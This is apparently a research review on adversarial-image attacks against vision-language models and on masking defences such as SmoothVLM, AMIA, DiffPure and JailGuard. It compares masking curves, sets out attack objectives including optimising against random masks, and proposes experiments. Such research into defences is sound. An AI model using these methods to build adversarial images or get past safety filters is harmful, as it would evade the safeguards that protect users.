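The difference is easiest to see with two versions of the same picture, one clean and one adversarial. Choose a set S of token positions and build a hybrid that is adversarial in S and clean everywhere else:

$$\tilde{e}_i(S) = \begin{cases} e_i^{\text{adv}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ e_i^{\text{clean}} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

Let ASR(S) be the attack success rate with this hybrid, and let Sᶜ be every position outside S. S is sufficient if ASR(S) is about as high as the rate with the full adversarial image. S is necessary if ASR(Sᶜ), the rate when S is clean and the rest is adversarial, is near zero.

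So "S is necessary" means that everything outside S is insufficient. GTM's results, which use zeros in place of clean tokens, show that the other 95% of the tokens usually can't sustain the attack, but they don't show whether the 5% can.

A made-up example shows how the 5% could fail. Suppose every token of an adversarial image pushes the model towards the attacker's text, and the attack works if the pushes total at least 90 units. Of the 576 tokens, 29 strong ones supply 30 units and the other 547 supply 70, so each strong token pushes about eight times as hard as an ordinary one.

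| Test | Remaining push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 100 | Works |
| Window over 16 ordinary tokens | 98 | Works |
| Window over 16 strong tokens | 83 | Fails |
| All 29 strong tokens masked | 70 | Fails |
| Only the 29 strong tokens kept | 30 | Fails |

Real models don't add up contributions this neatly. But the example reproduces the plateaus, the valleys and GTM's success, even though most of the attack lies outside the strong tokens and no small set of tokens could sustain it. Masking results alone therefore aren't enough to distinguish this image from one in which the 29 tokens account for the whole attack.

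### Keeping only some of the tokens

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a keep-only test on an optimised adversarial image. The closest experiments are on token pruning, which makes vision-language models faster by discarding most of the image tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the SafePTR team, measured how pruning affects jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5. The test sets were FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV, which pairs jailbreak prompts with various images.

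With all 576 image tokens, the average attack success rate was 54.01%. Keeping only the quarter ranked most important by each of six pruning methods raised it to between 59.83% and 63.22%, while keeping a random quarter lowered it slightly, to 52.73%. Almost any quarter of the tokens is therefore enough for these jailbreaks.

This is evidence against critical tokens in visible-harm pictures, at least if a critical token is one whose removal alone makes the attack fail. If an attack needed one particular token, a random quarter of the tokens would include it only one time in four. If it needed five, a random quarter would include them all about once in a thousand times. ASR should have dropped steeply, unless the attacks succeeded mainly because of the user's text. That is plausible for JailBreakV, whose attacks rely heavily on the prompt. But on MM-SafetyBench alone, ASR stayed near 60% even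 with 80% of the tokens discarded at random.

Chen and colleagues may have been able to break the same type of attack by pruning only 5% because the harmful content sits in a few dozen tokens that largely duplicate one another. A random quarter of the image would include about seven of any 29 such tokens, which might be enough for the attack to work. Pruning half of the group would also leave enough, and the attack would fail only once nearly the whole group was gone, which would fit the sudden collapse between 2.5% and 5%. This is only a guess, and the pruning of the user's text could account for some of the difference. An optimised perturbation might behave quite differently, since it has no visible object that several tokens could depict.

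Wang, Lyu and colleagues' explanation for the rise in ASR also matters for anyone designing a keep-only test. The attention weights that a language model gives to its input sum to one, so when some tokens disappear the others get more weight. Counting image tokens only, let M be the total unnormalised attention on the harmful tokens and B the total on the rest. The harmful tokens' share is

$$\rho = \frac{M}{M + B}$$

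If M is 20 and B is 80, M's share of the total is 20%. Deleting three-quarters of B raises that share to 50%, even though the harmful tokens haven't changed. A test that deletes everything outside S could therefore make S look more powerful than it was in the original image. Replacing the tokens outside S with clean ones largely avoids this problem, because the clean tokens still take up attention.

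The choice of which image tokens to prune can affect safety even when many are pruned. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) pruned 25%, 50% and 75% of the image tokens at different layers of Qwen2.5-VL. Removing the tokens that received the least attention from the later half of the text made the model refuse more jailbreaks. On one validation set, pruning at layer 13 raised the refusal rate from 20% to 37%. Removing the tokens that received the most attention made the model much less safe. These results support the idea that some tokens matter more than others, but because each test removed at least a quarter of the tokens, they aren't evidence that a few tokens carry an attack.

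The remaining question is how to run the missing test, and research on ordinary pictures offers a good template. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, took photographs that a model understood when they were clean but misread when they were blurred, noisy or dark. They gave the model the degraded photograph and swapped in clean tokens a few at a time, starting with those that scored highest on

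$$r_i = \left\langle h_i^{c} - h_i^{d}, \; \nabla_{h_i^{d}} \log p(a_c \mid x_d, q) \right\rangle$$

Here hᵢᶜ and hᵢᵈ are the clean and degraded versions of token i, x_d is the degraded photograph, q is the question, and a_c is the answer the model gave to the clean photograph. The score multiplies the change in the token by the answer's sensitivity to that change, so it estimates how much restoring the token would help.

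In the four models with a vision encoder, restoring 12 to 23 top-ranked tokens inside the encoder recovered half as many answers as restoring every token. Restoring tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many tokens to reach the same result. A small set of tokens can therefore have a large effect by itself, at least for repairing damaged photographs. Without the random comparison, there would be no way to tell whether 20 tokens is a small number for the task.

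For an adversarial image, the researcher would instead start with the clean picture, insert adversarial tokens in ranked order, and record ASR after each step. The best place to swap tokens is just before the language model's first layer, because the text-token positions contain no visual information yet. In an experiment on conflicting pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that swapping all the image-token states inside the model reproduced 97–101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL, probably because Qwen2-VL had already moved some visual information into the text-token positions.

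Such a test could follow Bhutani and colleagues' main experiment, which used seven set sizes, from 1 to 256 tokens, and ten random orders for comparison. With 110 prompts, one ranked order and ten random ones would take 8,470 replies, less than a seventh of the number needed for one full sliding-window curve on LLaVA-1.5. If 29 ranked tokens brought ASR close to its full level and 29 random ones left it near zero, Zhang and colleagues' claim of an independent substructure would hold for that image. If ASR stayed low until the hybrid contained several hundred adversarial tokens, the attack would be spread across the image, even though masking 5% of the image is enough to make the attack fail.

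## The view that these attacks break under almost any disturbance

An attack can also fail under a small mask because it is fragile. Attackers usually don't optimize the image to survive later changes, so it may work only while almost all of it stays unchanged. In that case, the position of a mask that lowers ASR reveals little about where the adversarial effect is, since a mask elsewhere would have lowered it too.

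The evidence for this view comes from papers on defences and on how to measure attacks. Only one of them, by Zhang and colleagues, also reports a sliding-window test.

### Random damage to an adversarial square

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, measured how much random pixel damage an attack can withstand. They put adversarial squares into pictures and kept 300 pictures on which the attack worked against the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They then altered a random share q of the pixels inside the square by turning them black, swapping their colour channels or giving them random colours. A second language model judged whether the reply still meant what the attacker wanted. Blackening pixels stopped the attacks most reliably, and with enough black pixels the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to about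 5%.

Sun and colleagues call a square of m by n pixels unstable at level q, with error probability η, if

$$\Pr[\text{attack fails on } P'] \ge 1-\eta \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell_0(P', P) \ge \lceil q\,m\,n \rceil$$

Here P is the original square, P′ is the masked one, and ℓ₀ is the number of pixels in which they differ. In words, blacking out a fraction q or more of the pixels stops the attack with probability at least 1−η.

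The definition covers every choice of pixels, but the experiment tested only random ones, which spread fairly evenly over the square. Blacking out the same number of pixels in one corner might leave the attack working. The experiment also damaged only the square, where the attack was known to be, so it can't show that damage elsewhere would have stopped the attack.

An attacker who expects the masking can optimise for it, by looking for a square that works on average over many random masks t:

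$$\underset{P}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,\ell\big(\text{VLM}(I \oplus t(P)),\, Y_{adv}\big)\,\big]$$

I ⊕ t(P) is the picture with the masked square pasted in, and ℓ measures how far the result is from the attacker's goal Y_adv. Sun and colleagues found that these attacks almost never succeeded. The optimiser ran for 8,000 steps, about 50 minutes on one graphics card, and didn't reach the loss that a working attack needs. A longer or better search might find a more robust square, so this result partly reflects the limits of the search. The choice of attack also matters. One of the two attacks in the paper tries to make all 576 image tokens resemble those of a target picture, such as a photograph of a bomb. Its goal depends on every token, so there is little reason to expect that only a few are critical.

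A defender usually doesn't know where the square is, so SmoothVLM, the defence that Sun and colleagues built on these results, blacks out random pixels across the whole picture. It masks several copies differently and takes a majority vote of the replies. With ten copies, ASR stayed under 5%. But the vote makes attacks look more fragile than they are. If a single mask stops an attack 80% of the time, the attack will fail on at least half of ten copies 99.4% of the time. With only 5% of the pixels masked and few copies, ASR was clearly higher.

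Sun and colleagues also say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to attacks that change every pixel slightly. Two of the three published sliding-window curves come from attacks of that kind, so the 5% result may not apply to them.

### Blacking out whole blocks

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *AMIA*, tested larger masks on images that did have perturbations all over. Their defence divides the picture into 16 blocks and uses a separate encoder φ to compare each block vᵢ with the user's text T:

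$$s_i = \cos(\phi(v_i), \phi(T))$$

The defence blacks out the three blocks with the lowest scores, on the reasoning that the user's question probably doesn't need them. In LLaVA-1.5, three blocks contain 108 of the 576 image patches. The defence also instructs the model to state the intention of the request, with attention to safety, before replying.

In the main results, which combine the two parts, the average rate of successful defence rises from 52.4% to 81.7% across models and test sets. A separate comparison tests the masks alone on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with each of four adversarial images paired with each of 200 harmful requests, for 800 combinations. The table shows the paper's defence rates converted to ASR.

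| Defence | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Three least related blocks black | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| Three random blocks black | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Instruction only | 21.5% | 63.7% |
| Instruction and least related blocks | 10.5% | 63.0% |
| Instruction and random blocks | 11.1% | 58.7% |

Masking random blocks stopped the attacks almost as well as masking chosen ones. The 1.5-point gap is 12 replies out of 800, which could easily be chance. The choice of blocks mattered more for ordinary questions, where random masks lowered accuracy by five points and chosen ones by less than two.

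This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that any disturbance will break the attack. The encoder picks blocks that are irrelevant to the question, which may not be the blocks that matter to the attack, so both sets of blocks being compared are more or less arbitrary with respect to the attack.

The size of the drop is also compatible with the attacks depending on critical tokens. Random masks stopped about 31% of the attacks that had worked. If an attack depended on tokens in a single block, masking three of the 16 blocks at random would cover that block 19% of the time. If it depended on two blocks and masking either one was enough to stop it, the figure would be 35%.

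More than two-thirds of the successes remained when almost a fifth of the picture was blacked out. Some of those may not have needed the image, because every request ended with an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeing phrase. Zhang, Miao and colleagues don't report how often the same requests succeed with an unaltered image. If that rate is near 40%, the masks removed nearly all the successes the perturbation had added and the attacks were very fragile, but if it is near zero, most of the attacks survived.

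### Rebuilding the picture

DiffPure (2022) adds random noise to the whole picture, without trying to find the attack, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. This tends to remove the attacker's small adjustments too.

Zhang and colleagues compared their own defence, which masks the top 5% of image tokens, with DiffPure. DiffPure brought ASR to 0% in all 15 combinations of three models and five goals for the prompt-specific attack, and in every setting of the fixed-sentence and leaking attacks. Those settings include the moving square of 320 pixels, where masking the top 5% left ASR at 13.64%. They didn't run DiffPure on the jailbreak images.

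Both views predict this result. If a few tokens carry the attack, cleaning the whole picture cleans them too. But the comparison shows that a defence can bring ASR to zero without locating anything, so a near-zero ASR under a token mask isn't enough to show that the mask found the right tokens.

DiffPure also alters images heavily. In one test, the user asked for the total price of two bottles of wine in a photograph. The undefended model read the labels and correctly answered $249.98, but after DiffPure it answered $233.98 because the cleaning had garbled the text. Attacks that fail after this treatment may still work after lighter damage.

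JailGuard uses lighter damage to detect attacks. It alters the picture several times and compares the model's replies, assuming that an attacked picture will produce less consistent ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it cut the ASR of jailbreak images from 68–97% to 1–2%. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, found a smaller reduction, from 67–76% to 15–22%, with their own jailbreak images on Qwen2-VL. An image without the adversarial perturbation led to no harmful replies in that test, so the perturbation caused the remaining successes. JailGuard misses an attack when the altered copies produce similar replies, so some of these attacks probably survived most of the alterations.

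### Changing an answer without controlling it

If attacks are finely tuned, it should be much easier to push a model off course than to make it write something in particular. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two effects separately in *VisInject*. They used seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", seven ordinary pictures and four open models, and changed no pixel value by more than 16. They compared 6,615 pairs of replies, with each pair containing one reply to the clean picture and one to the attacked picture.

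By a simple measure of text similarity, 66.4% of the attacked replies differed clearly from the clean ones. A language model that compared the same pairs by meaning rated 46.6% as substantially changed. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and two contained the phrase itself.

The average combines very different results from different models. BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs, never changed its answer. In the other three, between 98.6% and 100% of replies changed, and about 1.1% contained some of the attacker's content. BLIP-2 first halves the picture's width and height, which averages neighbouring pixels, and then compresses it into 32 vectors. Liu and Lao suggest that either step might remove the perturbation, but they didn't test this.

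The way they made the images explains part of the gap. They first optimised a picture to produce the target phrase, as in other universal attacks, then passed it through a second network, AnyAttack, which turns it into faint noise that can be added to any photograph. AnyAttack preserves the general subject better than the exact words. For example, an image meant to make the model ask for a card number made it describe a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. Bailey and colleagues optimised the final image directly, with smaller pixel changes, and got their exact sentence 94% of the time. The 0.756% figure is therefore evidence that a payload is easily lost in transfer from one image to another, but it is a poor guide to how robust a directly optimised image is.

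Liu and Lao also don't compare their main results with random noise of the same strength. The similarity measure counts changes in wording, so ordinary noise might disturb many replies as well.

Their distinction is still useful for reading a masking curve. When a window brings ASR to zero, the model may have returned to its clean answer, or it may be writing something that matches neither that answer nor the attacker's text. Sun and colleagues saw the second outcome on MiniGPT-4, another open model, where light masking often stopped the attack without restoring a correct description of the picture. A valley full of such replies would suggest that the unmasked tokens are still distorting the model's output and that the mask only kept it from producing the attacker's exact text.

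### Damage to a few tokens and damage to all of them

The plateaus are the best evidence against the claim that any disturbance breaks an attack. Replacing a run of image tokens with zeros changes those tokens severely, yet at most positions it barely affected ASR. Two of the curves used exact string match, so on their plateaus the model still wrote the attacker's nine-word sentence with every character correct.

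They were also universal images, and an image that has to work with many prompts may tolerate some disturbance that a prompt-specific image would not. Zhang and colleagues published no curves for prompt-specific images, and those curves might not have plateaus.

The plateaus and the random-pixel results are compatible, because the two kinds of mask do very different things. Suppose a defender blacks out each pixel of a LLaVA-1.5 picture with a probability of 10%. One image patch has 196 pixels, so the chance that it escapes completely is

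$$0.9^{196} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one in a billion. The mask damages all 576 patches at once, and self-attention in the encoder then mixes the damage further. Sun and colleagues give their input size as 224 by 224 pixels. If the model enlarged those pictures to 336 by 336 after the masking, each patch would cover only about 87 of the original pixels, but the chance of escape would still be just one in ten thousand.

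A 16-token sliding window leaves the other 560 tokens unchanged. If every token contributed equally to the attack, the window would remove 16/576 of the total, or 2.8%. A disturbance that reduced every token's contribution by 10% would weaken the attack as much as zeroing about 58 tokens.

The made-up image from the previous section has 100 units of push, and its attack needs 90 to work. The attack survives a window over 16 ordinary tokens, but random pixel masking that weakens every token by 15% would leave 85 units, so the attack would fail. An attack can therefore produce long plateaus and still fail when a defender slightly damages the whole image.

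Whether an attack breaks depends on the amount of damage as well as its spread. When only 5% of the pixels are black, nearly every patch still loses some of them, yet more of Sun and colleagues' attacks survived at that level.

### Masking the same number of random tokens

The two views differ most clearly on masks that cover a few scattered tokens. Zeroing 29 random tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image instead of the top 29, with the same prompts, would distinguish between them, but Zhang and colleagues' results don't include this control. If almost any disturbance breaks the attack, random sets should lower ASR as much as the top 29 do. If random sets leave ASR almost unchanged, the chosen tokens matter more than others.

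Results in between are harder to interpret because a random set will sometimes include critical tokens. The table shows the expected results for an attack that always works without a mask and always fails when the top 29 tokens are set to zero.

| How the attack depends on its tokens | Expected ASR with 29 random tokens zeroed |
|---|---|
| One critical token | 95% |
| Five tokens, and losing any one is fatal | 77% |
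| 29 tokens, and losing any one is fatal | 22% |
| 29 tokens, and only losing most of them is fatal | Nearly 100% |
| Losing any 29 tokens is fatal | 0% |

Zeroing a random set of tokens could reduce ASR to 22% even if 547 of the 576 tokens were irrelevant to the attack, so that result would be weaker evidence of fragility than it seems. Testing smaller random sets would settle whether the attack is fragile. If the attack has 29 critical tokens, zeroing one token at random should leave ASR at about 95%.

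A high ASR under random masks wouldn't prove that the attack's effect comes entirely from the chosen tokens. In the made-up image, 29 random tokens supply only about 5 of the 100 units, so masking them rarely stops the attack, even though most of its effect comes from outside the strong tokens.

Running the control on ten random sets of tokens, with 110 prompts each, takes 1,100 replies, or about an hour at 3.28 seconds per reply. Some token vectors are longer than others, and zeroing a long one is a bigger change, so a careful version would also match the random tokens to the chosen ones in vector length.

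Chen and colleagues prune the tokens furthest from a safety instruction, and they also leave this control out of their main results. The random blocks in *AMIA* are the closest published equivalent, but they cover pixels, and the comparison set wasn't chosen for its importance to the attack.

Wang, Wang and Zhang came close, because their method starts with random token masks. For each adversarial image, they masked 96 random sets of tokens and recorded the log-probability of a reply that begins "Sure" under each mask. They fitted a linear model to those 96 values to estimate each token's contribution, and selected the 15 tokens with the highest estimates. They then measured how masking those 15 changed the model's internal state, and built a defence that pushes the state away from that direction while the model writes.

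On Qwen2-VL, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, this defence lowered the attack success rate of jailbreak images from 67.27% to 6.06%. A direction computed from the entire image lowered it only to 46.82%. The 15 tokens gave a much better direction than the whole image, which favours the view that some tokens matter more. However, the comparison has no version with 15 random tokens, as its "random noise" row uses a random direction instead. The 96 log-probabilities per image would show directly how much masking random tokens weakens these attacks, but the paper's main results don't include them.

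## The view that the mask itself changes the answer

A drop in the curve may also come from the zeros themselves. Vision-language models are almost never trained on images containing a run of zero vectors, so their behaviour on such images is hard to predict. The zeros might make the attack fail regardless of what the masked tokens contributed. This differs from fragility, where the attack fails because it loses finely tuned content. If the zeros are the cause, a milder replacement in the same slots should leave the attack working.

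### Blacked-out photographs

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers and called it missingness bias, an error that comes from how the researcher represents missing content. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they filled the removed areas with black. In the vision transformer, they could drop the vectors of the removed patches before the first self-attention layer, and the remaining vectors kept their position markers.

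One experiment removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of the picture black, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which describe the mask better than the photograph. Its answers changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was gone, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original one. ViT-S usually kept its answer, and when it didn't, it tended to choose something related. Retraining on pictures with half of the squares missing made ResNet-50 much steadier and hardly changed ViT-S, which suggests that unfamiliar input had caused ResNet-50's instability.

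In another experiment, similar to what GTM does, Jain and colleagues ranked the squares of each picture by importance, removed the top ones and counted how often the answer changed. On ResNet-50, a random ranking changed answers about as fast as the model's own ranking, so a changed answer was no evidence that the ranking was right. On ViT-S, with dropped patches, the model's own ranking changed answers clearly faster than the random one. Without a random ranking for GTM, it is hard to tell which of these two cases its results resemble.

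In Jain and colleagues' tests, blacking out pixels also affected ViT-S far less than ResNet-50, and dropping the patches affected it even less. This is reassuring for pixel masks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, whose encoders are vision transformers. The bias may also be fairly superficial in classifiers, since *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that a linear correction to the output scores was enough to reduce it. But the sliding-window test applies its zeros after the encoder, feeding them into the language model, and doesn't drop anything.

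### What a zeroed token does in the first attention layer

Attention gives each token three vectors. The query determines which tokens it draws on, the key determines how strongly other tokens draw on it, and the value is what they receive. For a text token with query q, one attention head in the first layer computes

$$o = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

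where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the key.

The layer first rescales every token to a standard size, but a zero vector stays zero. In Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, the key and value are each the token multiplied by a matrix, so a zeroed token has a zero key and a zero value. Its score is 0, and e⁰ is 1. It therefore takes a share of the attention and gives nothing back. Let m be the number of zeroed tokens and D the total of e^{sᵢ} over all the others. Compared with real deletion, zeroing shrinks the output to

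$$o_{\text{zeroed}} = \frac{D}{D+m}\; o_{\text{deleted}}$$

Suppose the sequence has 650 tokens and GTM zeroes 29 of them. If the other 621 have an average e^{sᵢ} of 1, the output shrinks by 4.5%. If their average is 0.1, D is 62.1, and the 29 zeroed tokens receive 32% of the attention. The mask then weakens everything the text token attends to in that head, including the user's words.

Qwen2-VL, the model behind all three published curves, adds a learned bias to every query, key and value. A zeroed token's value is therefore the bias b_v and not zero. This makes no difference to the tokens that read it, because every value contains the same bias and the attention weights aᵢ sum to one:

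$$\sum_i a_i (W_v x_i + b_v) = \sum_i a_i W_v x_i + b_v$$

The key bias does matter. Qwen2-VL rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a zeroed token's score depends on where it is. A window of zeros can receive more attention at one position than at another, so the mask's own effect may vary along the curve.

The masked slots also fill up again. In Vicuna, a zeroed token has a zero query, so it attends equally to itself and every token before it, including the developer's instructions and the earlier part of the image, and receives the average of their values. The model rescales each vector before every later step, so even a small average enters the next computation at full size. From then on, the slot holds a mix of earlier text and image, which may include some of the attack.

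*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) measured the effect of this refilling. In four models, the experimenters set all the image vectors to zero after one layer, then either let later layers refill them or reset them to zero after every layer. Accuracy was lower with refilling in all four models, by 4.7 to 35.2 percentage points. Follow-up tests on three of the models used four replacements other than zeros, including mean vectors and matched random noise, and none produced a comparable gap. The sliding-window test and GTM both zero their tokens once and let them refill, but they zero far fewer tokens, so the damage should be smaller.

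### Zeros and other replacement values

An experiment on image encoders shows that zeroing can give misleading results. Some encoders, such as DINOv3, have register tokens, which are extra slots that belong to no patch and serve as working space. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that zeroing these tokens cut classification accuracy by 36.6 points and accuracy at outlining objects by 30.9. Replacing them with mean vectors, matched noise or registers from other images disturbed the network far less. DINOv3 therefore depended on having ordinary values in those slots, but not on the registers of that particular image.

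A valley in a masking curve could arise in the same way. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies image tokens as register-like if they are more than two standard deviations longer than average. If a window of zeros covers one of these tokens, the attack might fail even though the attacker put nothing important there. The model's ordinary answers would probably suffer too, so running the same windows over the clean image would help identify such a valley.

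Mean vectors are the simplest alternative to zeros. The object-localization experiments used a single vector averaged over ImageNet's validation images, and masked random tokens for comparison. A mean vector has roughly the right scale and isn't specific to any one image, but an average of very different tokens may not resemble any real token.

The evidence on whether this is better than zeros is mixed. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced what each layer's components add to the image tokens with means, zeros or noise. Means preserved the model's behaviour best, while zeros and noise did more immediate damage. In LLaVA-1.5, *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) found little difference between zeros and a vector trained to represent "no picture". That comparison replaced the whole image and measured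 how well a method reduced hallucinations, so it doesn't closely match masking a narrow window. Still, the case against zeros looks stronger for the Qwen family, which is where the published curves come from. Zhang and colleagues describe their mask as a zero vector or a mean embedding but report no comparison of the two.

Another option is to sample the missing content. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf and colleagues drew plausible pixels for the covered region, given the pixels around it, and averaged the classifier's output over S draws:

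$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\big(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, \hat{x}_i^{(s)}\big)$$

Here c is the class, x₋ᵢ (written with a backslash in the formula) is the picture without region i, and x̂ᵢ is one sampled filling. A token version would fill the window with tokens from ordinary pictures and average the ASR over several draws. Averaging would keep the result from depending on a single odd filling, but with ten draws the curve would take ten times as much computation.

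Inpainting uses an image generator to paint over the region. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) chose it in *Don't Just Look, Intervene* to find the parts of a picture that decide a model's answer to a question, reasoning that a blur can leave a region's meaning intact and a flat colour adds a meaning of its own. Their inpainting also adds meaning, because a second model first lists what should and shouldn't appear in the region to make the correct answer false, and the generator paints accordingly. That suits a search for decisive evidence, but in a masking curve it would mix the effect of losing the old content with the effect of adding the new. Inpainting also changes pixels, so the encoder would have to recompute all the image tokens.

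The researcher normally still has the clean version of an adversarial image, so they can replace a masked token with the matching clean token instead of guessing at a substitute. The clean token is an ordinary vector that belongs in that position and depicts the same scene.

### Swapping in vectors from another run

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on Qwen3-VL-8B, copying internal vectors from one run of the model into another. The attacks were visible commands on pictures of document pages, with no adversarial perturbation. Some told the model to append a marker to its answer, some to put the answer in a special format, and some to replace it with a fixed phrase.

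For each page with a command, they made a neutral page that described the command without giving it. They then took the difference between the two runs at the command's positions A:

$$\delta_A = h_A^{\text{command}} - h_A^{\text{neutral}}$$

Adding δ_A to the neutral run gives it the vectors of the command run, which tests whether those vectors can cause the attack. Subtracting δ_A from the command run tests whether the attack stops without them. The comparisons were a random change of the same size at the same positions, and δ_A applied at other positions in the document.

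On 131 documents, subtracting δ_A stopped all three kinds of attack. But for commands in images, the random change also stopped the appending and formatting attacks completely, and it stopped the replacement attack at one of the two layers tested. A disturbance can therefore stop an image attack without containing anything specific to that attack. Adding δ_A to the neutral run was more informative because it made the model carry out each of the three commands at least sometimes, which neither comparison ever did.

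A sliding window tests only whether masking stops an attack, and random changes also stopped attacks. The keep-only test instead puts adversarial tokens into a clean image and checks whether they produce the attack. A random disturbance is very unlikely to make the model write an attacker's nine-word sentence.

In another experiment, on 48 documents, Liu and colleagues removed tokens by blocking all other tokens from attending to them in every layer. Blocking a matched set of positions away from the command barely changed the success rate of the image attacks, which went from 53% to 49% for appending and from 79% to 80% for formatting. The model's scores on ordinary questions stayed between 52.88 and 56.00 under every block tested. Blocking attention is closer to real deletion than zeroing is, and it seems to have few side effects, at least on documents. Like token pruning, it leaves more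 attention for the remaining tokens.

### How much masks disturb ordinary answers

If masks were generally disruptive, they should also spoil the model's answers to clean pictures. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided each clean picture into a 7 by 7 grid, set the pixels of selected squares to zero and compared the model's answer with its original one. On a scale where identical answers score 1, the average similarity was 0.928 for BLIP-2, 0.909 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.916 for LLaVA-1.5. The answers to the masked pictures scored only 0.46 to 0.48 when compared with an unrelated text.

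So the answers mostly kept their meaning. Ai and colleagues don't state how many squares they masked in this check, and they covered pixels, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of zero vectors in the language model. A similarity of 0.92 also allows for a changed word or two, which would fail an exact string match.

For zeroed tokens, the best figures come from GTM. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues report "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, a test of general picture understanding. Their appendix shows a larger loss for Qwen2-VL:

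| Test | No mask | GTM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 62.3 | 56.8 | 5.5 points |
| HR-Bench-4K (small details in very large pictures) | 67.62% | 61.75% | 5.87 points |

A drop of 5.5 points from 62.3 is a loss of about 9%, which is more than "virtually no" degradation. The zeros themselves may not have caused all of the loss, because on a clean picture GTM will mask some tokens that the question is about. Running MM-Vet again with mean vectors in the same slots would help separate the two causes. If the score rose back to about 62, the zeros would have caused most of the loss.

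Either way, the loss is small compared with a fall in ASR from 100% to nearly zero. The plateaus also count against a general mask effect, since the model usually still produced the attacker's sentence when a window was set to zero. Neither observation rules out the possibility that a few slots are sensitive to masking, or that the attack is easier to disrupt than an ordinary answer.

Random masks provide another baseline. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) used them with image classifiers in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They masked an eighth of each picture, either where their method located evidence for the correct label or in random places. On a set of bird photographs, a vision transformer's accuracy fell by 18.5 points with the evidence masked and by 2.6 points with random masking. On skin lesions, a ResNet's accuracy fell slightly more with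 random masking (3.6 points) than with targeted masking (2.5 points).

With a finer grid, random masks sometimes caused larger drops. Achara and colleagues take this as a sign that the masked images had become too unlike the training data. The shape of a mask can therefore matter as well as its size, so a random control for GTM should scatter its tokens about as widely as GTM does.

### The same windows with zeros and with clean tokens

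The most direct way to measure the mask's own effect is to run each window twice, once with zeros and once with the matching tokens from the clean picture. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) applies a similar principle to another kind of visual token, changing only the tokens' content while keeping the prompt, the picture and the number of tokens fixed.

Let ASR₀ be the rate with no mask, and ASR_zero(j) and ASR_clean(j) the rates when the window at j holds zeros or clean tokens. The drop on the ordinary curve then splits into two parts:

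$$\mathrm{ASR}_0 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{zero}}(j) = \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_0 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(j)}_{\text{loss of adversarial content}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(j) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{zero}}(j)}_{\text{effect of the zeros}}$$

Suppose replacing a window of tokens with zeros lowers ASR from 100% to 10%, but replacing the same window with clean tokens lowers it only to 85%. Then only 15 of the 90 points come from removing the adversarial content, and the other 75 come from the zeros. If clean tokens also lower ASR to 10%, the valley comes entirely from removing the adversarial content.

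| ASR with zeros | ASR with clean tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The attack needs the adversarial content of those tokens |
| Low | High | The zeros broke the attack |
| High | Low | The clean tokens pull the model back towards its ordinary answer |
| High | High | The attack doesn't need those tokens |

The third row shows why the split isn't perfect. A clean token removes the adversarial content but also adds evidence about the real scene, which may compete with the attack, so the second term of the equation can be negative. A run with mean vectors would help, since they remove the adversarial content without adding evidence about any particular scene.

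Low rates in both runs would show that the zeros weren't the cause, but they wouldn't prove that the attack is concentrated in those few tokens. A fragile attack might also fail when clean tokens replace a small part of it. The evidence for critical tokens would be much stronger if clean tokens produced the same narrow valleys as zeros and left the plateaus intact.

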